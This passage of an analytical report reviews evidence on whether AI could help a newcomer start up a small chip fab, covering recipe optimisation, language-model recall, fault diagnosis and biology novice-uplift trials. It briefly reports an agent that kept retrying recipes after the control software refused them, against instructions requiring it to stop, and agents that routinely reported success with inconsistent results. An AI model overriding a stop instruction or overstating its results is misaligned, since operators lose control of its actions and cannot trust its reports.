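Six process engineers with doctorates played. The winner, who had more than seven years of experience, reached the target for $105,000. To make the same progress, the three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three juniors, who had less than a year's experience. Three people with no process experience also played for reference, but Kanarik and colleagues based their conclusions about expertise on the engineers.

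The computer players used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when every trial is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried recipe, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is larger for recipes unlike those already tried. A second formula combines the two numbers to choose the next experiment. The most successful of the three algorithms used a rule of this form:

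score = μ − κ·σ

Here μ is how far the model predicts the recipe will miss the target, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the search favors uncertain recipes. The algorithm tries the recipe with the lowest score. Suppose the model predicts that recipe A will miss by 10 nm, with an uncertainty of 1 nm, and recipe B by 14 nm, with an uncertainty of 5 nm. If κ is 2, A scores 8 and B scores 4, so the algorithm tries B. A is safer, but B has a better chance of being very good, and the result will improve the model either way.

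Each of the three algorithms played 100 times, beginning with 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less than the expert's $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues stopped the rest at that cost, except for one that they let continue until it reached the target at $739,000. If the 32 opening recipes counted as one batch, that attempt used 385 recipes. The expert would have used about 84 at the engineers' average of four per batch. The algorithm therefore needed between four and five times as many wafers, and the gap in cost was wider because the batch charge applied to almost every recipe it tried.

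The algorithms did badly at the start because they had no prior information about etching, and 32 random points are very few for 11 settings. An engineer already has a good idea of which settings widen a hole and which make it taper. The engineers lost this advantage near the target, where correcting one measurement tended to upset another. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms could change many at once.

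Kanarik and colleagues therefore had the expert start the work and an algorithm finish it. The best version reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, half of what the expert had spent alone. If the expert handed over too early, the combination usually cost more than the expert working alone. Much of the saving was also lost if the expert handed over too late, after spending money on slow fine-tuning.

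The expert also told the algorithm which range of each setting to search. Within those ranges, about one random recipe in 370 met the target, so this advice alone improved the odds ninetyfold. Much of what the expert contributed was therefore just eleven ranges, which are easy to write down, although knowing them took years of experience.

The game leaves out most of what makes a new process hard. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because real wafers, machines and measuring instruments vary too much for a clean comparison, but a fab has to cope with that variation. The simulation also omitted earlier steps that could leave residue and later steps that the hole could spoil. The players saw the result of every recipe immediately, while a fab may not discover a problem until the final test.

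### Recalling what is already known

Language models could supply some of the knowledge that the algorithms lacked. Researchers have tested them on this job more than on the other two, mostly with exam-style questions.

*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests on atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. In one test, models received a description of a machine and a request such as "grow ten cycles of alumina", and had to choose the right gas lines. On 30 such tasks, the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.72, and o3, from 2025, 0.96. The models did worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature and on those with counterintuitive chemistry.

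In another test, seven experts graded GPT-4o's answers to 70 open questions about the technique. Its answers tended to be less accurate when the questions were more specific. That makes it less useful to a fab, which usually needs a particular number for a particular machine. But GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) reports more recent scores for an open model of the same name, which has 27 billion parameters and special training in semiconductor engineering. The model scored 49.7 per cent on its developers' own test of semiconductor knowledge and reasoning, while a general model of the same size scored 42.5 per cent. The best open model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 67.7 per cent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer the company's best model, scored 88.0 per cent, and the paper mentions no special semiconductor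 training for it. Using a stronger general model therefore raised the score far more than the special training did.

The Micius team also tested models on multi-step semiconductor tasks, with steps such as searching files, running specialist software and analysing the results. Micius-Flash scored 62.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3 per cent. The tasks took place entirely on computers, and many of the team's other tests concern chip design rather than manufacturing.

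There is therefore strong evidence that language models can recall published process knowledge, at least for well-known techniques. When a fault appears, a newcomer could use them to find likely causes it would otherwise miss, including some from neighbouring fields. The models can't recall what chipmakers never published, except for anything that has leaked into their training data.

### Planning the next experiment

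The etching game suggests using a language model to choose the first experiments and then Bayesian optimisation to fine-tune the process. Recent work in other fields supports this approach.

*Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) compared several ways of finding good mixtures of ingredients in 24 categories. After five trials, a language model working alone was best in 14 categories. After 20 trials, a method combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation beat the language model alone in 20 of the 24. The language models were most reliable at choosing which ingredients to vary, while Bayesian optimisation was most reliable at deciding how much of each to use. The study also let three AI agents (language models that can use software tools) run the optimisation themselves, but none did significantly better than the fixed combination.

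Experts can still do better than a language model on its own. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a search for a better catalyst, with 25 settings to adjust and a limit of 160 experiments. The language model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of specialists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

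*La Agente Óptima* also reports a more worrying study, in which researchers replaced the measured results of experiments with shuffled ones and the agents performed about as well as before. The agents had evidently been choosing experiments based on their training and hardly using the new data. Agents that do this would be of limited use in a new fab, where the faults that take longest to fix are often peculiar to its own machines. Adding an explicit method for choosing experiments recovered the lost performance, so the problem may lie as much in how people use the models as in the models themselves.

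Agents can also be inconsistent. In a test that Yanguas-Gil reviews, agents tuned five simulated deposition processes, looking for the shortest exposure to each gas that still gave full growth. They almost always reported success, and the growth was close to the maximum. But the exposure times they chose varied widely between runs, even from the same starting point. A fab could run the agent several times and compare the answers, which is easy with a simulator but uses up wafers on a real machine.

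Another approach is to train an algorithm before using it on the machine. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, trained a neural network to imitate an etching process, then trained a second one to work backwards from the desired result to the settings. They report that the second network reached its target in five rounds, well ahead of both Bayesian optimisation and human experts. One of the researchers worked for Lam, and the measurements are much the same as in the etching game. The five rounds don't include collecting the data to train the first network, which a newcomer would have to do itself unless it could get the data from its equipment maker.

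### An agent that wrote recipes for a real machine

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent test, in which an AI agent controlled the recipes of a real sputtering machine. Sputtering knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a surface as a thin film, and chipmakers use it for metal layers. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, with Claude Fable 5.1 in charge of all the films that counted.

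The task was to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The agent received the target and the machine's past deposition rates for each material, but could not see any earlier recipe. Penkov and colleagues decided in advance that a thickness within 3 per cent of the target would count as a success.

The first two mirrors were about 20 per cent too thick. The fault was in the laboratory's records, since the machine was now depositing carbon 30 per cent faster than they stated. People measured the mirrors with X-rays and gave the agent the results. It then fitted its own simple model, in which each layer's thickness is

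thickness = r·(t − t₀)

where r is the deposition rate, t is the exposure time, and t₀ is a delay of about six seconds before material starts to build up. With new exposure times from this model, the third mirror missed the target by 2.26 per cent. After one more correction, the fourth missed by 0.79 per cent. Use of the AI models cost $42.28.

The agent could not have found the rate at which this machine deposited carbon that week in any publication, and the laboratory's notes were wrong. Once it had measurements from two films, the agent corrected the error in one round.

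It made some poor decisions too. It assumed that ruthenium would build up at the same rate in a thick base layer as in the very thin ones, which left the base layer a third too thin. It didn't correct this when measurements revealed the problem. It considered only the average thickness and ignored changes from the bottom of the mirror to the top. When the control software refused its recipes, it kept trying, although its instructions required it to stop.

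People also did much of the work, including loading the samples, taking and interpreting all the measurements, and amending the agent's instructions seven times. In one run, the operator forgot to load a sample, and the agent completed the whole recipe on an empty holder because it could not detect the mistake. A separate AI session had to extract the deposition rates from an archive that lacked the recipe for the best earlier sample and listed one set of results under the wrong sample.

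Penkov and colleagues had also planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe but did not do so within the study, so we can't tell whether the agent did better or worse than a technician, who might well have made the same correction. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. Still, the study is direct evidence that a current language model can write a working recipe for one real machine and improve it from a few measurements. A fab would need the same for hundreds of steps, many with results much harder to measure than the thickness of a film.

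### Simulations in place of wafers

If wafers are scarce, engineers can do some of their experiments in simulation, but they need skill to make the simulator match the fab's own machines. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses a language model to help calibrate a simulator for a method of etching deep trenches in silicon. After each simulation, the program gives the language model the gap between the simulated depth and wall angle and those measured on a few real wafers. The model then generates new values for the simulator, which compete with values from random search and a conventional learning algorithm.

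*AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026) describes the opposite use, in which data from a simulator is used to train an AI model to diagnose real devices. Device simulators calculate how current flows through a transistor or diode. Wong's group simulated many diodes with slightly different properties and trained a simple model to infer those properties from the electrical measurements.

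The model did extremely well on simulated diodes it hadn't seen, but gave absurd answers for real ones, such as layers metres thick. Real measurements contain noise and physical effects that the simulator had left out. Wong's group improved the results by adding noise to the training data and using a neural network that had to compress each electrical curve into a few numbers. The improved model could estimate the temperature of real diodes about as well as a method a specialist had designed by hand.

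Wong's group has also used language models to write input files for the simulator. That could save a newcomer a lot of time, since such software is hard to learn. But even with a correct input file, the user still has to judge whether the simulation resembles the real device.

Engineers could also check AI-written recipes and process flows against physical limits before running them. Banad and Sharif (2026) argue in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* that a plausible recipe isn't good enough, because one that is 95 per cent physically valid is scrap. A checking program could reject a flow that heats the wafer more than its existing layers can tolerate, or one that calls for something the machine can't do. Banad and Sharif would go further and build the limits into the AI model itself, because rejecting a bad recipe doesn't improve the next one.

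Banad and Sharif only propose this and report no experiment. It would probably catch many beginners' mistakes, but a program can check only the limits someone has given it. Penkov and colleagues' control software did not flag the recipe that produced mirrors 20 per cent too thick, because the recipe was valid for a machine that matched the software's records.

Lithography is well suited to simulation because engineers have good models of how light forms an image. *VPEvolve* (2026) tests an agent that edits the recipes for correcting mask shapes so that the printed pattern comes out as intended. The agent gets only ten evaluations per case, which is more realistic than allowing unlimited evaluations. However, the evaluations are run in software, not on printed wafers.

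### Diagnosing faults from a fab's own data

Diagnosis is probably the most valuable of the three jobs for a new fab, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

Engineers at the German chipmaker Infineon have connected a language-model agent to the company's database of past investigations into failed chips and to its internal wiki. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes a test of the agent on 15 typical questions, such as what to do after finding a void in a chip's plastic package. The best version scored an average of 3.6 out of 5.

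The scores are approximate because a language model graded the answers against reference answers, and the same model ran the best version of the agent. The agent also ran on open models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than today's. The pattern of results may last longer than the scores. Giving the agent more documents improved its answers, while extra tools for reasoning about causes made no consistent difference. The clarity of the question and whether the records contained the relevant information mattered more than how Dobrovsky and colleagues set up the agent. A new fab would have no archive of past investigations for such an agent to use.

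*SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a system that analyses a map of the failed dies on a wafer, names the pattern, suggests a cause and recommends a change to the recipe in under a minute. It identified the pattern correctly on 129 of 140 maps (92.1 per cent). About two-thirds of the full collection of maps came from real production, and Kaushik generated most of the others with a program. The system's most serious errors were five defective wafers among the 14 it classified as clean.

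Finding the cause of a defect pattern is harder than naming the pattern, since a ring of dead dies can have several causes. Kaushik tested the system's suggested causes on only five cases, and GPT-4o scored them. The average score was 2.74 out of 5 when the system had only a description of the defect, 3.73 when it also had machine logs, and 3.60 when it had both the logs and similar past cases. However, Kaushik wrote the logs by hand, and a real fab's logs contain many more irrelevant alarms. Nobody checked whether the recommended changes would have raised the yield.

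### What has AI achieved in production?

Chipmakers have used software to adjust recipes and detect faults for about two decades, so AI in the broad sense is already part of every modern fab. It is much harder to find out what the newer systems add. There seems to be no public study that compares yield with and without a language-model agent, either in a single production fab or on two similar production lines.

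The impressive figures that vendors publish usually cover one selected task. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites the software company Synopsys, which reported speeding up one part of chip design by as much as 50 times. Wang points out that this does not mean the chip arrives 50 times sooner, because engineers still have to check the design and a fab still has to make it. Wang also mentions an August 2026 review of AI in fabs by the consulting firm McKinsey, but treats its figures as estimates, not as evidence of what AI caused.

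Even a chipmaker with complete data would have trouble measuring an AI tool's effect on yields, because yields normally rise as engineers gain experience and companies often introduce new software along with new machines. A fair test would need two similar production lines, only one of which used the tool.

Rapidus has made AI unusually central to its plans. Many fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, for instance by heating a hundred in one furnace, so each batch provides information about only one setting. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time at every step, so it can measure each wafer, adjust the settings for the next, and train AI models on the results. In principle, its engineers could test 25 settings on a lot of 25 wafers.

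Rapidus has not published any measured gain in yield from this system. Its reported trouble with SRAM doesn't show whether the AI helps, because nobody knows how Rapidus would have done without it. But plenty of data and enthusiasm for AI have evidently not been enough to remove its difficulties.

### Replacing experts or multiplying them

The tests differ a great deal in how close they came to the conditions of a fab.

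| Study | Main job | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues | Planning | One simulated etching step |
| Penkov and colleagues | Planning | Real films from one machine |
| Yanguas-Gil | Recall and planning | Exam-style questions and simulated machines |
| *Micius-Flash* | Recall | Exam-style questions and software tasks |
| Wong | Diagnosis | Simulated devices and some real diodes |
| Dobrovsky and colleagues | Diagnosis | A chipmaker's records |
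| Kaushik | Diagnosis | Recorded and artificial wafer maps |

None of these studies tested whether an AI system could make a full process flow work. The closest, by Penkov and colleagues, involved one machine and a product with two alternating materials. AI's ability to do process integration is therefore almost untested. Frontier models might be good at it, since it requires keeping track of many interactions at once, but there is no direct evidence.

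Language models can already replace some specialists when the task is recalling knowledge. If a small team has nobody who knows much about polishing or doping, a model can give it a reasonable grounding in both. This matters more to a small fab than to a large one, which already employs people who know each step. A model could also fill the kind of gaps in knowledge that delayed Britain's bomb designers.

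For planning, AI has mostly made already competent people more capable. The expert in the etching game halved the cost by working with an algorithm, in large part because the expert set the ranges it searched. Language models may be able to provide such ranges for well-known processes. The natural next experiment is to replay the game with a current model in the expert's place, and then with a beginner who has access to one. Trials in biology have already done something similar with novices.

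The team probably needs less expertise of its own if it can detect the AI's mistakes quickly. Penkov and colleagues' X-ray measurements showed after the first mirrors that the carbon rate was wrong, and seeing that the mirrors were 20 per cent too thick didn't take years of experience. For steps like that, a beginner with good instruments could rely on an AI system fairly safely. But when the only symptom is a chip that doesn't work at the end of a long process, a confident wrong diagnosis could waste weeks, and an experienced engineer would be much more likely to question it before processing more wafers.

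## Does AI help beginners with work that needs practised hands?

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of AI help for beginners in a cleanroom, the dust-free room where a fab processes its wafers. The nearest evidence comes from biology laboratories. AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons, so researchers have measured how much the models help beginners with lab work. This work resembles chipmaking in that it takes many steps over days or weeks, contamination can ruin it, and an early mistake may stay hidden until the end. But biologists do much more by hand than fab workers do.

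### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

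The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked but could not ask a person for help. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

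The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended almost every session (79.7 against 62.5 per cent), but this comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept coming. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them finish.

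The internet group's result in cell culture may matter more for the argument about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard, because beginners normally learn from an experienced colleague how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. More than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is awkward to describe. At least one skill usually learned by apprenticeship can also be learned from demonstrations and repeated attempts.

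### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished the three tasks. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase.

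Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group (about nine people) and 27 per cent of the AI group (about 21) would finish. They clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, but the trial can't rule out the 2.25-fold increase in the rate that they expected from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

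Requiring three successes in a row also makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Suppose people succeed at each task independently, 40 per cent of the time without AI and 48 per cent with it. About 6.4 per cent would complete all three without AI and 11 per cent with it, a difference that a trial of this size would probably miss. Going by the yield arithmetic for long flows, small improvements like this would add up to a great deal over a process of several hundred steps.

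Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that AI helps. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. A modest benefit still seems most likely.

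The trial also left out much of what a fab builder would find hard. Someone else had equipped the laboratory and bought the materials. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to make them work as one sequence, so the trial did not test anything like process integration.

### Answering questions and doing the work

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants used language models and the internet, while others used only the internet. Ten participants, none with a scientific background, alternated between the two conditions.

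In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners' accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it. The paper describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Beginners with AI beat human experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

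The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between the studies' results. A likelier explanation is that a model can do nearly all of a written task alone. On most of the question sets, the models scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On one, the best model got 60.5 per cent and the assisted beginners got 42.2 per cent. Beginners could improve their scores by copying the model's answers more often. In a laboratory there is no answer to copy, so beginners have to describe the problem well enough for the model to help, recognise bad advice, and carry out good advice with their own hands.

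In the computer study, AI made no clear difference on the task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already supplied the information AI would have found. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a fab team that already had a complete process flow would gain less from AI's recall than a team starting from textbooks.

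Beginners were also too confident. When people with AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45 per cent of the time. People without AI did worse, at 35 per cent, so the models didn't cause the problem. But a fab that acted on such answers would waste a learning cycle more than half the time.

### Unpractised hands or bad advice?

A later study of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models suggests that the beginners in the Hong trial lacked some of the knowledge of what to do, as well as the skill to do it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the DNA assembly task, which began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely at a computer.

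Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41 per cent. In the original records, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Measured against those 56, the success rate was only 21 per cent, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given the wrong advice.

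The practical barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case fewer than 41 per cent of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But some of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was a mistake about explicit facts, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and cope better with badly worded questions.

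Other results from mid-2025 models may be going out of date too. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou repeated 50 widely cited tests of language models on 20 newer models. They found that 44 per cent of the original effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures that no longer occur in newer models. But these tests measured only the models, and people's ability to use a model in a laboratory may improve more slowly.

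No laboratory trial with beginners and 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, likely in part because such trials take so much effort. The Hong trial needed laboratory space for 153 people for eight weeks, and its results came out about six months after it ended. Models change so quickly that those tested in a trial of this size are likely to be out of date by the time the results come out.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives some evidence of what 2026 models can do on their own, without a beginner. It tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the data that the scientists had at the time and had to say what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right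 next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

The marking criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good. Twenty decisions are also a small sample. Still, a fab faces much the same kind of decision at the end of each learning cycle. The need for hints is a particular problem for beginners, because the hints would most likely come from someone experienced. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Working scientists were using AI a lot, but it was helping them less in the laboratory.

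### Coaching through a headset

A model could give better practical advice if it could watch the work. In the Hong trial, a model received only what the participant typed or photographed, and 40 per cent of participants with AI never uploaded a picture. A group at Harvard has built APEX, a system that watches continuously, and tested it in a cleanroom (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*).

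The user wears goggles that film what is in front of them. Several AI agents, built on Google's Gemini models, identify the equipment, work out which step of the written procedure the user has reached, and display the next action. The system also draws on recordings of experts doing the same job, including where their hands moved and what they looked at. It displays a warning if the user makes a mistake, such as entering twice the required power. In tests on four kinds of mistake, the system recognised them 96 per cent of the time on average.

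Lin and colleagues compared experienced users, beginners with the headset, and beginners with only the equipment manual. The tasks were etching a sample, spinning a thin liquid film onto a wafer, and printing a pattern with light. Beginners with only the manual often failed to finish, or produced films far from the right thickness. In their first session, beginners with the headset worked about as fast as experienced users and got the film thickness right on the first attempt.

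This is the most direct evidence that AI can help beginners with manual work in chipmaking, but it is much weaker than a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues do not report assigning people to the groups at random, and several of the researchers work for the company whose staff wrote the headset's software. The manual was also a poor comparison, because it explains how a machine works in general, while the headset gave step-by-step instructions for the specific job. A printed checklist or a ten-minute video might have closed much of the gap, as YouTube seems to have done for cell culture.

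The beginners also only had to operate machines that already worked, using procedures that experts had developed. The result suggests that AI can pass on practical skill quickly once somebody has it and has recorded it. A newcomer's fab has no experts to film, so it would need recordings from elsewhere, which would show different machines in a different room. But if it hired one experienced technician, a system like this could help the rest of a small staff copy that person, and might make the technician's departure less damaging.

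### Turning experts' habits into written advice

Language models might also draw out knowledge that experts have but don't mention when asked. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutors. They gave GPT-4o 320 short exchanges in which a child had made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and a better one from an expert. They then asked the model to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

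The rival advice was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, divided them into five groups of 85 to 99, and gave each group different advice or none. Everyone then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. The table shows how many points higher, on average, experts' replies to the same mistakes scored than the beginners' replies.

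| Advice the beginners received | Experts' lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Written by the model without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Written by the model from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Written by the model from the exchanges, any number of steps | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

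The best of the model's advice reduced the experts' lead by 0.52 points more than the framework from the expert interviews did, a statistically significant difference. Almost all of the improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly in usefulness. The second step in the model's advice was to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of the beginners who read it opened their replies with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview framework also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten possible strategies.

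In the tutoring study, therefore, the model found a habit that the experts could easily have described if asked. By the distinction used in the laser and sapphire studies, that is unrecorded knowledge rather than skill that resists description. It is also unclear how much the scores mean, because experienced human tutors agreed fairly well with GPT-4o about which replies were caring but less well about which were useful.

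Unrecorded habits can still be valuable in a fab. Experienced operators might, for example, always run a few blank wafers through an etching machine after cleaning it, to rebuild the film of residue on its walls, even though the written procedure doesn't mention this. A model that compared the machine's logs with the yields could detect the habit and recommend it. It would have a better measure of success than the tutoring study had, because working dies are easier to count than caring replies. But the model would need a large record of good practice to learn from. GPT-4o's advice was unreliable when Cho and colleagues gave it only one to three exchanges. A new fab's logs would mostly record beginners making mistakes.

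An earlier study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found the same kind of benefit in ordinary work. It followed 5,179 customer-support workers at a software company as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve customers' problems, and it suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34 per cent for new and less skilled workers and close to zero for the most skilled. The weaker workers also began to write more like the best ones, which suggests that the assistant was spreading the best workers' habits.

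The company did not introduce the assistant at random, but the study covers thousands of people doing their real jobs, so it is stronger evidence of practical value than the tutoring experiment. It suggests that AI can help train new staff at a company that already has good staff. An established chipmaker opening a second plant would be in that position, but a secret fab would not, unless it had obtained the records of a working fab. Support workers also handle many similar problems a day and learn within minutes whether a reply worked, while engineers at a new fab may see a particular fault only once and wait weeks for the result.

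### Which work in a fab still needs hands?

Machines already do most of the handling in a modern fab, including loading wafers, spreading photoresist, running recipes and recording the results. The beginners at Harvard were learning to do by hand some jobs that a production fab automates. Automation can also be more consistent than practised people. In *Robotic chip-scale nanofabrication for superior consistency* (2025), researchers used a robotic arm to develop the resist on small experimental chips and compared its results with those of three human operators. For the wider devices, average electrical resistance varied by 2.1 per cent between the robot's chips and by 7.2 per cent between the humans'. The advantage was smaller for narrower devices, where other variations probably mattered more.

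A fab that buys such machines therefore avoids many of the manual difficulties that held people back in the Hong trial. The machines also give an AI system better information, because they log their pressures, temperatures and times automatically, whereas a beginner in a biology laboratory may not think to mention that a sample stood too long on the bench. So results from computer-based tasks such as Lam Research's etching game, which had no manual part, may apply to more of the work in a fab than in a biology laboratory.

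Maintenance still takes practised hands. Technicians regularly open a machine, remove residue, replace worn parts and put everything back so that it holds a vacuum. Some of the skill is noticing a damaged seal or feeling that a part has not seated properly. No published trial seems to have tested AI coaching on this work. It looks reasonably well suited to coaching through a headset, since it follows a fixed order and much of it is visible. Technicians can also check their work quickly by pumping the machine down and watching for leaks, then running a blank wafer and counting the particles on it. Beginners could learn from these checks within a day, much as participants in the Hong trial learned cell culture by trying again. They would have less room for error, though, because a small fab may have only one machine of each kind to practise on.

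Cleaning is harder to coach because the contamination that matters doesn't show on camera. If a technician wipes a chamber with the wrong cloth or touches a clean part with a dirty glove, the video would look the same as if the job had been done correctly. Particle counts reveal some of these mistakes, but a trace of metal may go unnoticed until the transistors malfunction weeks later.

Finding the cause then requires the two things that the biology studies suggest beginners and AI do worst: choosing the next experiment, which the agents in *LabBench* did poorly without hints, and noticing physical details that were never logged. An experienced technician might remember that a supplier had changed its gloves that month. A beginner might have seen the new gloves too, but would have to realise that they were worth mentioning to the AI.

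## How much could AI shorten the start-up of a small fab?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a fab that started up with AI help and a similar one that started up without it. A simple model can still indicate where AI would save time and roughly how much:

start-up time = B + N × C

B is the time it takes to build the fab and install its machines, N is the number of learning cycles needed to reach a working yield, and C is the length of each cycle. AI would mostly reduce N. Good advice on the first recipes could raise the starting yield, leaving fewer faults to find, and good diagnosis could remove more of the remaining loss in each cycle. AI can shorten B and C much less, because builders still have to put up the cleanroom and wafers still have to pass through every machine.

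### How long a cycle takes

Fabs often measure processing time in days per mask layer, where a layer is one round of patterning and all the steps that go with it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, the average is 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and the best fabs manage 0.8. The article predates chipmakers' use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in production. At that time, a 28 nm chip with 40 to 50 layers took roughly 40 days, and a 7 nm chip was expected to take 80 to 85. A 180 nm process has roughly 25 layers, so its wafers would take 25 to 38 days at the average pace.

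Wafers spend much of that time waiting. A lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but the robot can't collect the lot until the last wafer is finished, perhaps 45 minutes later. Commercial fabs also keep their expensive machines busy, which creates queues. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab running far below its capacity can avoid them. A small fab with no customers could do that, and could also move wafers in lots of two or three. This spare capacity might halve its processing time without any help from AI, as long as its machines didn't break down too often.

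Some cycles take longer because they need a new mask. Leachman found that chipmakers made many mask changes early in the life of a process, some to fix specific yield problems. In an eBeam Initiative survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering, mask makers needed about a week to produce and ship a 28 nm mask.

AI could speed up the testing and analysis at the end of a cycle. Suppose a cycle consists of six weeks of processing and two weeks of analysis. If AI reduced the analysis to two days, the cycle would be about a fifth shorter, and even instant analysis would shorten it by only a quarter.

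### A worked example

Leachman described the surveyed companies' progress with the formula

L(t) = L0·exp(−λt)

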